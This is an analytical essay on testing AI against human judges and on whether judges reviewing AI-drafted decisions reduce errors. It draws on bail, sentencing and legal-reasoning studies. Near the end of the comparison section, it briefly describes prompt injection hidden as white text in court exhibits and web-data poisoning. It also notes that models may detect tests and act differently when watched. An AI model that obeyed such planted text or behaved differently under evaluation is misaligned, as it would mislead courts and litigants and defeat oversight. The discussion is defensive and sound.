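| Public acceptance | Separate class | Surveys of litigants by group, and rates of compliance and appeal; none of these shows that the review works |

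## Comparing AI with human judges on a judicial task

Some reasons for requiring a human judge depend on what AI can do, and checking whether they still hold means comparing AI with judges. This comparison has to be made task by task, because judging involves many different tasks. Deciding one small claim can involve adding up invoices, choosing between two accounts of a conversation, working out how much notice a landlord should have given, and predicting whether a debtor will keep up instalments. An AI system might be far better than a judge at adding up the invoices and far worse at choosing between the accounts, and a single overall score would hide both differences.

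The comparison also depends on which judges are used, because judges differ from one another. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland mentions an American judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another who granted it to 88%. A test of whether AI is "as good as a judge" should specify whether that means a typical judge, a good one or whichever judge would otherwise have heard the case.

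Judges should also work from their usual files. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and criticise laboratory studies for giving people only a short list of relevant facts. Real judges also get police reports, victims' statements and a lot of unhelpful material. In one well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending relatively well, but the researchers told them after each guess whether it was right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback, which judges rarely get.

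### Tasks with an outcome to check

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person would return to court if released. When a defendant is released, researchers can check the prediction without having to agree on what justice requires. This makes bail one of the easiest judicial tasks to study, but it still presents two difficulties.

The selective-labels problem is that nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail 300, and 105 of those released fail to return to court. An algorithm would also jail 300, but it would jail 100 whom the judges released and release 100 whom the judges jailed. Court records show that 40 of the people it would newly jail failed to return, so jailing them would have prevented 40 failures. Nobody knows how many of the people it would newly release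 would have failed to return, because they were in jail. The algorithm would reduce total failures from 105 to 75 if 10 of them failed to return, but increase the total to 125 if 60 did.

We can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something that nobody wrote down. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as $f(X)$ and the judge's as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $X$ is the recorded facts. $U$ is useful information that only the judge has, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and it makes judges better than one would expect from the records. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise that makes judges worse, such as tiredness or a misleading impression of someone's manner.

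The omitted-payoff problem arises when a comparison scores judges only on risk, although they also weigh other things. A sentencing judge may imprison someone for a grave crime even if that person is very unlikely to reoffend. A researcher who treats every prison sentence as a prediction of reoffending would count this one as a mistake, although the judge made no such prediction.

Both problems would arise if the small-claims court used AI to predict which debtors will keep up with instalments. The court has payment records only for debtors whom judges allowed to pay that way. A judge may also allow instalments for someone who will probably default, because that person would lose their home if they had to pay the whole sum at once.

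### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems using bail cases from New York City. Judges there were legally required to consider little besides the risk that a defendant would not return, which left less room for omitted payoffs. To deal with selective labels, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges. Because the city assigns these cases to judges almost at random, both groups see similar defendants on average, and the people whom lenient judges release show roughly how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

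The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. In another, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. A city could not have had both reductions in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

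Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest group. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general habits without the noise.

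A judge who seems mistaken may have different values, or may know something the researchers don't. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test that allows for both possibilities. Among defendants of the same race and age, for example, it looks for cases in which a judge released a group that failed to return more often than a jailed group possibly could have. The test again uses the behaviour of similar people released by more lenient judges to calculate the highest possible rate for the jailed group. A judge who fails the test has ranked the two groups' risk in the wrong order, and neither private information nor a general attitude to risk can explain the error. The test requires an assumption about which characteristics may affect a judge's values, because if every characteristic could, any pattern of decisions would be defensible.

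Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 cases in all. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes, and under a different assumption about their values, at least 32% did. Most of the mistakes involved defendants at very low or very high risk, because the judges responded too little to the difference between them.

The working paper also estimates the effect of letting an algorithm decide instead of judges. It scores the results by combining the share of released defendants who fail to appear with the share of defendants jailed. When the algorithm took over only the very low-risk and very high-risk decisions that judges were getting wrong, the results were never worse than before and up to 20% better, even on pessimistic assumptions about the missing data. When it took over every decision, the effect depended on how heavily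 jailing was weighted against missed court dates, and with some weights the results were up to 25% worse. Whether the algorithm should replace the judge therefore depended on the defendant, even for one task in one city.

These findings are now history. The arrests took place more than a decade ago, and the algorithms worked from a table of facts about each defendant, not from the case file. Many of the risk scores in actual use are simpler still. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial scores which, given one defendant who will fail and one who won't, would rank the two correctly 64% to 73% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. They also describe a comparison by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors, did worse than judges deciding alone and recommended cash bail too readily. An algorithm built by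 researchers therefore beat judges in one setting, while a score that courts really use lost to them in another. A rule-maker needs results for the particular tool the court would use. (Even then, a tool that beats judges may not help them when it only gives advice, which researchers have tested separately, including in a randomised trial.)

### Tasks with no agreed right answer

No later event shows whether €200 was the right deduction for a damaged carpet. Researchers have mostly studied decisions like that by giving AI and people the same invented case and looking at what changes their answers.

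In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and law students had responded the same way. The judges were strongly affected by sympathy but not by precedent. The evidence on judges is rather limited, however, because only about eight judges saw each version.

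Even when Posner and Saran (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to take sympathy into account, it would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which reports this result, is a summary that they had an AI model draft and then edited.

Another experiment concerned choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute involving more than one state. Participants played a judge deciding whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident, some under a fixed rule and others under a more flexible standard. According to the University of Chicago's account of a lecture by Posner, the human judges reached inconsistent results and made occasional factual and legal errors, while the AI models made no errors. But an "error" here meant a departure from what the law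 literally required, and a judge applying the flexible standard may have departed from it on purpose, because such standards are meant to leave room for discretion.

The results can count in AI's favour. Few people would want their case to depend on whether the judge liked them, and a system that applies the same rule to a charming landlord and a rude one does what courts promise. Posner draws nearly the opposite conclusion, noting that law students also apply rules rigidly and asking whether anyone would want students as judges. On this view, experienced judges depart from the rules because they have learned when following them would be unjust, while AI has learned only the "official story" that judges tell in their published opinions.

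Posner's argument assumes that experience makes judges wiser. It might also make them more confident in their sympathies, and neither experiment can distinguish the two. A rule-maker can get further by asking what the law allows in the task at hand. Suppose a tenant misses a deadline by a day because of an operation. If the law lets the court extend the deadline for good reason, a system that never extends it is making a legal error, however consistent it is. If the law allows no extension, the judge who grants one is the one departing from it. Formalism is therefore a virtue in some of the court's tasks and a defect in others. (Posner also wants a human to decide the closest cases "so we can argue about it", which is a point about answerability.)

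Larger experiments with somewhat newer models produced results broadly similar to Posner's. For *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and with legal professionals, some of them judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the result. When told either to follow the law or to do justice, the models largely ignored the other consideration. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide, but remained much more rigid than people.

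Not every study describes AI as a strict formalist. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments on whether someone has broken a rule. A rule's text and purpose can conflict, as when an ambulance enters a park that bans vehicles. At least some of the models responded to both text and purpose much as people did. A model may read a rule in light of its purpose and still refuse to set the rule aside for a sympathetic litigant. These are different skills, so a small-claims court would need to test for both.

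### What counts as reasonable

Much of a small-claims judge's work involves standards such as "reasonable notice" or "reasonable cost". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models for the reasonable amount in 25 situations, including how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how long a building project may overrun. They asked each model each question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 members of the public, asking about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount.

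The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers. The two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four. The models' answers were also much more alike than people's. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, while people's answers varied widely and tended to be longer. In effect, the models turned a flexible standard into a fixed 24-hour rule, which suits landlords a little better than the public's view would.

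On some questions, the models favoured governments and companies more than people did. The typical model would let the state detain an immigrant for 90 days before deportation, while the typical person would allow 10. Models accepted clauses that stop a former employee from working for a competitor for 12 months, while people accepted 6. For permits to demonstrate, however, the models favoured lower city fees than people did. Across all the questions, the models' answers were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. Patel and colleagues regard these findings as preliminary.

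The study compared the models with the public rather than with judges, whose answers might also be closer to those of the older and more educated respondents. The researchers also told the models to give a number without reasoning, and the questions contained almost no facts. A system that reads a tenancy agreement and an exchange of messages before drafting a decision might answer quite differently. The small-claims court can use the study as a list of things to check, above all whether its system picks the same convenient figure in every case and whom that figure favours.

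### Choosing a yardstick

A court that wants to compare its AI system with its judges must decide what counts as a good decision. Agreement with past rulings is the easiest measure to use, since the court already has thousands of them, but it can be very misleading. If claimants win 85% of the court's cases, a program that always finds for the claimant agrees with 85% of past rulings. Past rulings also contain the judges' mistakes and biases, and the model may have been trained on published rulings, in which case the test partly measures memory.

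The court can improve this measure by having two judges decide the same files separately. If they name different winners in one file out of ten, an AI system that disagrees with a judge equally often is doing no worse than a second judge would. Without knowing how often its judges disagree with each other, the court might reject the system for missing a level of agreement that they don't reach either.

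Some researchers use the judges' average as the benchmark instead. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The paper takes this as a sign that AI can sentence more accurately, but being near the average is a sign of accuracy only if the judges don't all err in the same direction. Suppose judges' deductions for the carpet are spread evenly from €150 to €250. The average is €200, and the typical judge misses it by about €25. A system that always deducts €190 misses it by only €10 and looks better than the judges. But if the right deduction was €250, the system is wrong by €60 and the judges by €50 on average.

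An advantage of using reversal on appeal as the measure is that a higher court, not a researcher, decides what was wrong. But few people appeal over a €600 deposit, and nobody learns whether the unchallenged decisions were right, which is the selective-labels problem again. Appeal courts also tend to defer to the original judge on the facts, which decide many small claims. A low reversal rate could therefore mean that the system decides well or that the losing parties don't appeal.

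A panel of experts can grade decisions without knowing who wrote them. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' contract law questions. They rated the AI's answers significantly higher than other professors' answers, and flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often. The same method would work for draft judgments, although deciding a case differs from explaining the law to a student.

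In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced adjudicators and judges marked AI answers to the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. Those marks are a year old and should not replace a test of current models. One judge said of a model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and that warning still applies. Graders in a hurry will overrate fluent text, so they need the case file and enough time to check the draft against it. Another language model also marked the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the panel's. A court should therefore compare automatic grading with its own judges' grading before relying on it.

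Another approach does not require knowing the right answers. The court changes something that should not matter, such as a party's name, the order of the documents or the quality of the spelling, and checks whether the result changes. It can do this thousands of times with an AI system, but not with a judge, who would remember the file. The method can prove that a system is unreliable but not that it is good, because a system that rejected every tenant's claim would be perfectly consistent. Someone also has to decide what should not matter. If sympathy is irrelevant to a war-crimes appeal, the judges in Posner's study failed a consistency test and GPT-4o passed it. Anyone who thinks sympathy is relevant would say that the judges passed and GPT-4o failed.

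Volokh's persuasion test, from *Chief Justice Robots*, is for questions that have no provably correct answer. A computer and several ordinary human practitioners do the same tasks, and a panel evaluates the results without knowing which are the computer's. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For judicial opinions, panelists judge whether each opinion persuades them that the decision is right. The test therefore accounts for mercy and common sense without defining them, because a panel that values them will find an opinion that lacks them unconvincing.

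Good writing can persuade a panel to favour a bad decision. An opinion that leaves out the tenant's best evidence may read better than one that struggles with it, and a panel that sees only the opinion won't know what is missing. Panellists may also share the blind spots of the judges they resemble. It would be sensible for the small-claims court to have a panel read the whole file and note any errors of fact or law before saying which decision is more persuasive. The court should also run consistency tests to catch any difference in how similar landlords and tenants fare.

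### How long a result lasts

A favourable result applies only to the model tested. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading models from 2025 advised on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal had come along and damages could fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers can defend either answer. A court that tested one model and then let its supplier switch to another could change its approach to contract law without any judge deciding to. A new version of the same model, or new instructions from the supplier, could also alter results, so the court needs to know about those too.

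A system's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the small-claims system is right in 98% of invoice claims and 80% of tenancy claims, and that 90% of claims concern invoices and the rest concern tenancies. Its overall accuracy is then 96.2%, and it produces 760 wrong drafts a year. If tenancy claims rise to 40% of the total, the same software produces 1,840 wrong drafts a year. The court could have foreseen this if accuracy had been published for each type of claim. But those figures would not cover types of claim missing from the test, such as building disputes that began to arrive after the legislature raised the financial limit.

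Once AI drafts the decisions, litigants can adapt to it. A company that brings hundreds of claims a year can try different wordings on a similar model and file whichever wins most often. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far advocacy sways a model's decision by having one model write the arguments for each side and another decide the case. More crudely, a party might hide instructions to the AI in an exhibit, in white text on a white page. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cites research by Google scientists on tampering with the web pages from which models learn, and says that for as little as $60 someone can buy expired web addresses, fill them with false material and influence a model's later output. Files from before the court introduced AI contain none of these tactics, because nobody then had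 a reason to try them.

Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Some recent models can detect that they are probably being tested, and their written reasoning occasionally mentions it. An invented appeal with two neatly varied facts is easy to identify as a test, and a published experiment may even be in the model's training data. The model's answers may then be more careful, or more strictly rule-bound, than its answers in routine invoice claims. The court can make detection less likely by testing with real files, in their usual format, mixed in with the day's claims. The quarterly samples used in institutional oversight also give the court a live error rate to compare with the original test's. If the live rate is clearly higher, the court should stop relying on the test, even before it knows whether the cause is the model, the cases or the litigants.

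## Testing whether a judge's review corrects the AI's errors

Even an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than a judge will make some, and the usual argument for review is that the judge will catch them. But a judge can also introduce mistakes by changing a draft that was right. A rule-maker who wants review to reduce errors needs to know how often the AI is wrong, how often judges correct its errors, and how often they change drafts that were right.

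### When review reduces errors

Suppose that every decision is either right or wrong, and that the AI's draft is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewing judge corrects. The wrongful override rate, $w$, is the share of correct drafts that the judge changes to wrong ones. After review, the wrong decisions consist of the wrong drafts that the judge missed, $e(1-d)$, and the correct drafts that the judge spoiled, $(1-e)w$:

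$$\text{error rate after review} = e(1-d) + (1-e)w$$

Review helps only if this is lower than $e$, the error rate without review. That happens when the judge corrects more drafts than they spoil, so that $ed > (1-e)w$. Solving for $e$ gives the break-even point:

$$e > \frac{w}{w+d}$$

Suppose the judge in the small-claims court corrects half of the wrong drafts ($d = 0.5$) and spoils one correct draft in twenty ($w = 0.05$). These numbers, like all the court's numbers, are invented. If the AI is wrong in 20% of its 20,000 drafts, the judge corrects 2,000 of the 4,000 wrong drafts and spoils 800 of the 16,000 correct ones, so the court issues 2,800 wrong decisions a year instead of 4,000. If the supplier then installs a model that is wrong in only 2% of drafts, the same judge corrects 200 of the 400 wrong drafts and spoils 980 of the 19,600 correct ones, so review raises the number of wrong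 decisions from 400 to 1,180. The break-even error rate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

The judge is no worse at reviewing than before, but the newer model leaves fewer wrong drafts to correct and more correct ones to spoil. The test can also be applied to only the drafts the judge changed, since review reduces errors when more than half of those changes are right. In the example, about 71% of them are right with the older model and 17% with the newer one.

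The result also depends heavily on what kind of reviewer the judge is.

| Reviewer | $d$ | $w$ | Break-even error rate | Wrong decisions if the AI is wrong in 20% of cases (4,000 without review) | Wrong decisions if it is wrong in 2% (400 without review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | None | 4,000 | 400 |
| Judge in the example | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% | 2,800 | 1,180 |
| Changes one draft in five at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 6,400 | 4,240 |
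| Ignores the draft, decides afresh and is wrong in 10% of cases | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes a draft only when almost certain | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% | 2,080 | 298 |

The judge who decides every claim afresh replaces the AI's error rate with their own. Once the AI is more accurate than the judge, only a selective reviewer like the one in the last row can still improve on the AI's accuracy.

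So far, every wrong decision has counted the same. If missing an AI error is $c$ times as bad as wrongly overriding a correct draft, the break-even point becomes $w/(w+cd)$. With $c = 5$, it falls to 0.05/2.55, or about 2%, and review is just about worth keeping even with the better model. But the rule-maker has to justify that weight, because a tenant who wrongly loses a deposit is harmed just as much when the mistake is the judge's. One possible reason is that an AI system repeats its mistake in every similar case, while a judge's mistakes are more scattered. A wrongful override could also be worse than a missed error. If the AI's typical mistake is €10 of interest and the judge's is picking the wrong winner, a missed error might be only a fifth as bad, and the break-even point rises to 33%.

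The formula leaves out the time judges spend on review. It also works better for deciding who wins than for deciding how much to award, where the court would have to count any amount within a reasonable range as correct. The example keeps $d$ and $w$ the same when the model improves, which is probably unrealistic because judges adjust to the quality of what they review.

### A randomised trial of bail advice

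Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' real decisions. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

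Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Since a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, this was effectively random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the arrested person's job, family and ties to the area, which the scores left out.

The analysis covers 1,891 people. The judge released 705 on a signature bond in the group with the advice and the same number in the group without it. Of those released without the advice, 211 committed a new crime and 218 missed a court date, compared with 202 and 221 of those released with it.

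Because of the selective-labels problem, these counts don't show how many people had to post bail unnecessarily, but random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the advice changed that number. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge releases more of these people on signature bonds when given advice, the judge must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them, even though nobody can identify which ones. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to compare the judge's error rates with and without the advice, and found no significant difference for any of the three outcomes.

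The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where they saw it and in 69.9% of the cases where they didn't, so the high agreement rate is not by itself evidence of heavy reliance. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the advice, but it is the rate for cases where the judge had not seen it.) Similarly, a court can't tell how much its judges rely on AI drafts by counting how often they accept them. An acceptance rate of 95% may mean that the judges approve almost anything, or that 95% of the drafts are right.

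The trial mainly tested whether the tool's advice improved the judge's decisions. For an oversight rule, it matters more whether the judge corrected the tool's errors, and here the results favour the judge. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Which did better overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail orders against releasing people who then miss court or commit a crime. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found clear evidence for the judge deciding alone once an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.63 times as much as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For violent crime, a weight of 0.35 was enough. The data did not clearly favour the tool at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

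In Dane County, it was useful to have a human decide because the tool was rather poor. But seeing a recommendation did not make the judge significantly better at recognising when the tool was wrong. These results are interim, from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

A larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), was less favorable to judges. It examined 62 judges' decisions in 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended jailing.

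A judge might override an algorithm out of leniency or because they think they can predict better. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient would do as well as it did, while one who chose the wrong people to release would do worse. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as the New York studies did.

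On average, the overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. If a judge overrides at random, $d$ and $w$ in the formula are equal, so review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

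The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which shows that human review can improve on it. But these judges would be hard to identify, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, for similar defendants, and had similar experience and political affiliations. The only notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seemed better at using information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also treated an out-of-state address as a stronger warning sign than it was. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to jail other defendants who were low-risk.

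The conditions were quite similar to those in the small-claims court. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. If the same pattern held in the small-claims court, counting each judge's changes would not show which judges to trust with the task.

The results from the two places conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, the tool did badly largely because it recommended bail so often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges could choose the right people to release. Their finding also fits a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. People who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone.

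Whether a judge is wrong to override an AI's recommendation depends on the goal. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score to recommend keeping low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this recommendation only 44% of the time. The score did influence judges, since people who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed it. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

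Age was a good part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the score counted youth heavily against them, while judges kept treating defendants under 23 leniently because of a long tradition of regarding the young as less blameworthy. The small-claims court would have the same omitted-payoff problem whenever a judge was more lenient than the draft, and it can't measure $w$ until somebody has decided how much leniency the law allows.

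Virginia's judges also appeared to use the score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find it useful. The 2024 version of their study reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. Other research is more favourable. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a study by Ho, who concluded that following AI recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. A review of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, also found small falls in both after courts adopted risk scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

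Ho also found that when the AI recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges rejected the recommendation disproportionately often for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An override can introduce a bias that the recommendation did not have, although rule-makers often defend human review as a protection against biased algorithms.

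Pressure on judges does not necessarily improve their choices. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. These judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of misconduct among defendants hardly changed. Instructing judges to override the AI more or less often may similarly change the number of overrides without improving them.

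### Automation bias

Lawyers have mostly worried about the opposite problem, automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that people may use a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through, and so miss errors in the output.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions one. They question whether Article 14 should place the awareness duty on providers, because the bias occurs where people use the system, and its causes include motivation and the way an organisation arranges the work, which the provider does not control. In the small-claims court, for example, the court decides whether a judge has two minutes or ten for each draft. The bias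 is also hard to prove, because that requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and a judge's signature on a draft does not show whether the judge considered it carefully or skimmed it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the research that judges rely too much on risk scores, and think this should calm fears about automation bias. That is a fair reading of studies in which judges rejected so much advice, but there is also evidence against it. In a natural experiment where only some bail cases came with an algorithm's recommendation, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

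This could happen even if the judges did not trust the algorithm. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Several judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac much the same thing. A judge who signs AI drafts for that kind of protection does not need a reminder about automation bias, because they may already know that the draft could be wrong.

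Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias. A judge might reject half of a system's recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones, so the court needs to know how often judges override recommendations that are wrong.

The warning in Article 14 of the Act is also one-sided, because it covers automation bias, which lowers the detection rate, but not wrongful overrides. Sterz and colleagues describe both failings, and attribute wrongful overrides to people trusting the system too little or themselves too much. A reviewer who heeds a warning about automation bias may change more drafts, including correct ones. Suppose the warning raises the small-claims judge's detection rate from 50% to 60% and the wrongful override rate from 5% to 8%. With the older model, which was wrong in 20% of cases, the court would issue 2,880 wrong decisions a year instead of 2,800. With the newer model,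 it would issue 1,728 instead of 1,180.

### Whether a draft judgment works like a score

None of these studies gave judges a draft judgment to review. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to make the bail decisions in Dane County. It was harsher than the judge, but no judge saw its answers. The small-claims court therefore can't take $d$ and $w$ from research on bail, and there are reasons to expect both to differ.

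One difference is the effort it takes to disagree. A bail judge does about the same amount of work whether or not they require bail, whatever the algorithm recommended. A judge with a finished draft can agree by signing it, but has to write new reasons to disagree. With 80 drafts to finish that day, the judge will probably let small doubts go, and so would wrongly override fewer drafts but also catch fewer errors.

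A draft may also change what the judge thinks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges were prone to anchoring, where people's estimates move towards a number they saw first, and to confirmation bias, where people favour evidence for what they already believe. A draft supplies both a number and an argument for it. A judge who would have deducted €160 for the damaged carpet after reading only the file may find €240 reasonable after reading three good paragraphs supporting it.

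On the other hand, a draft, unlike a score of 4 out of 6, contains dates, sums and citations that a judge can check against the file to find mistakes. This should help most with errors that are visible on the page. If the draft leaves out the tenant's photographs of the carpet, a judge who does not open the file will not learn about them from the draft.

Judges can find serious faults in AI-written judgments when they look for them. The Polish examiners in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* identified "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure in the work of 2025 models. But they were marking an exam, so their task was to find errors. Their success is better evidence of what judges can detect than of what they would detect in their ordinary work.

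Judges in a small-claims court would also have less to add than bail judges. The best bail judges seem to have beaten the algorithm by using facts it did not have. When the court decides a claim on documents, the AI and the judge read the same file. The judge may still understand it better, but has no extra information. The skill that made 10% of bail judges useful reviewers may therefore help little here, unless the court holds a hearing.

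With drafts, the bigger danger is probably that judges will miss the AI's errors rather than often override it when it is right, the reverse of what Angelova and colleagues found with scores. This is a guess based on how reviewing drafts differs from reviewing scores, and the court would need to test it with its own judges.

### Rare errors and lost practice

If a judge reviews 80 drafts a day and the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the judge sees 16 wrong drafts a day. At 2%, the judge sees one or two a day, and at 0.2%, about one every six days. It is hard to keep looking for errors that rare. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. The reviewing judge also gets little feedback, because few losing parties appeal.

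Lower detection can be a sensible response too. When the AI was wrong in 20% of cases, most of the judge's changes were right. At 2%, about five out of six changes are wrong, and a judge who discovers this should make fewer of them. That reduces wrongful overrides, but it also reduces detection, because some of the doubts the judge now dismisses are justified. The rise from 400 wrong decisions to 1,180 therefore applies to a judge who doesn't adapt. A judge who stopped making changes altogether would leave the total at 400, but review would then correct none of the AI's errors.

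The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Suppose that half of the older model's 4,000 wrong drafts contain obvious errors, such as invented cases, and the judge catches 90% of these. The other half contain subtle errors, such as a plausible misreading of a lease, and the judge catches 10% of these, so the overall detection rate is 50%. If the newer model produces only 400 wrong drafts, all with subtle errors, the detection rate falls to 10% even though the judge is as attentive and skilled as before. With $w$ still at 5%, the break-even error rate rises from 9% to 33%. Improving the AI can therefore weaken the case for review both by reducing the number of errors and by removing the ones that judges are good at finding.

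Rare errors make the detection rate hard to measure as well. If a panel decides a random sample of 1,000 claims afresh, and the AI is wrong in 2% of them, the sample contains about 20 wrong drafts. If the reviewing judge caught 10 of those, the best estimate of $d$ is 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. To estimate $d$ to within 10 percentage points, the court would need about 100 wrong drafts, which would require a random sample of about 5,000 claims, a quarter of the year's work. The wrongful override rate is much easier to measure, because nearly every file in the sample contains a correct draft.

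Over time, judges may lose the skill that review depends on. Sir Colin Birss could tell that ChatGPT's text was acceptable because he already knew the answer. Judges presumably gain such knowledge by deciding cases themselves, working from a disorderly file to a result. A judge who spends five years reading finished drafts gets much less of that practice, and a newly appointed judge may never get it. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people working with AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills".

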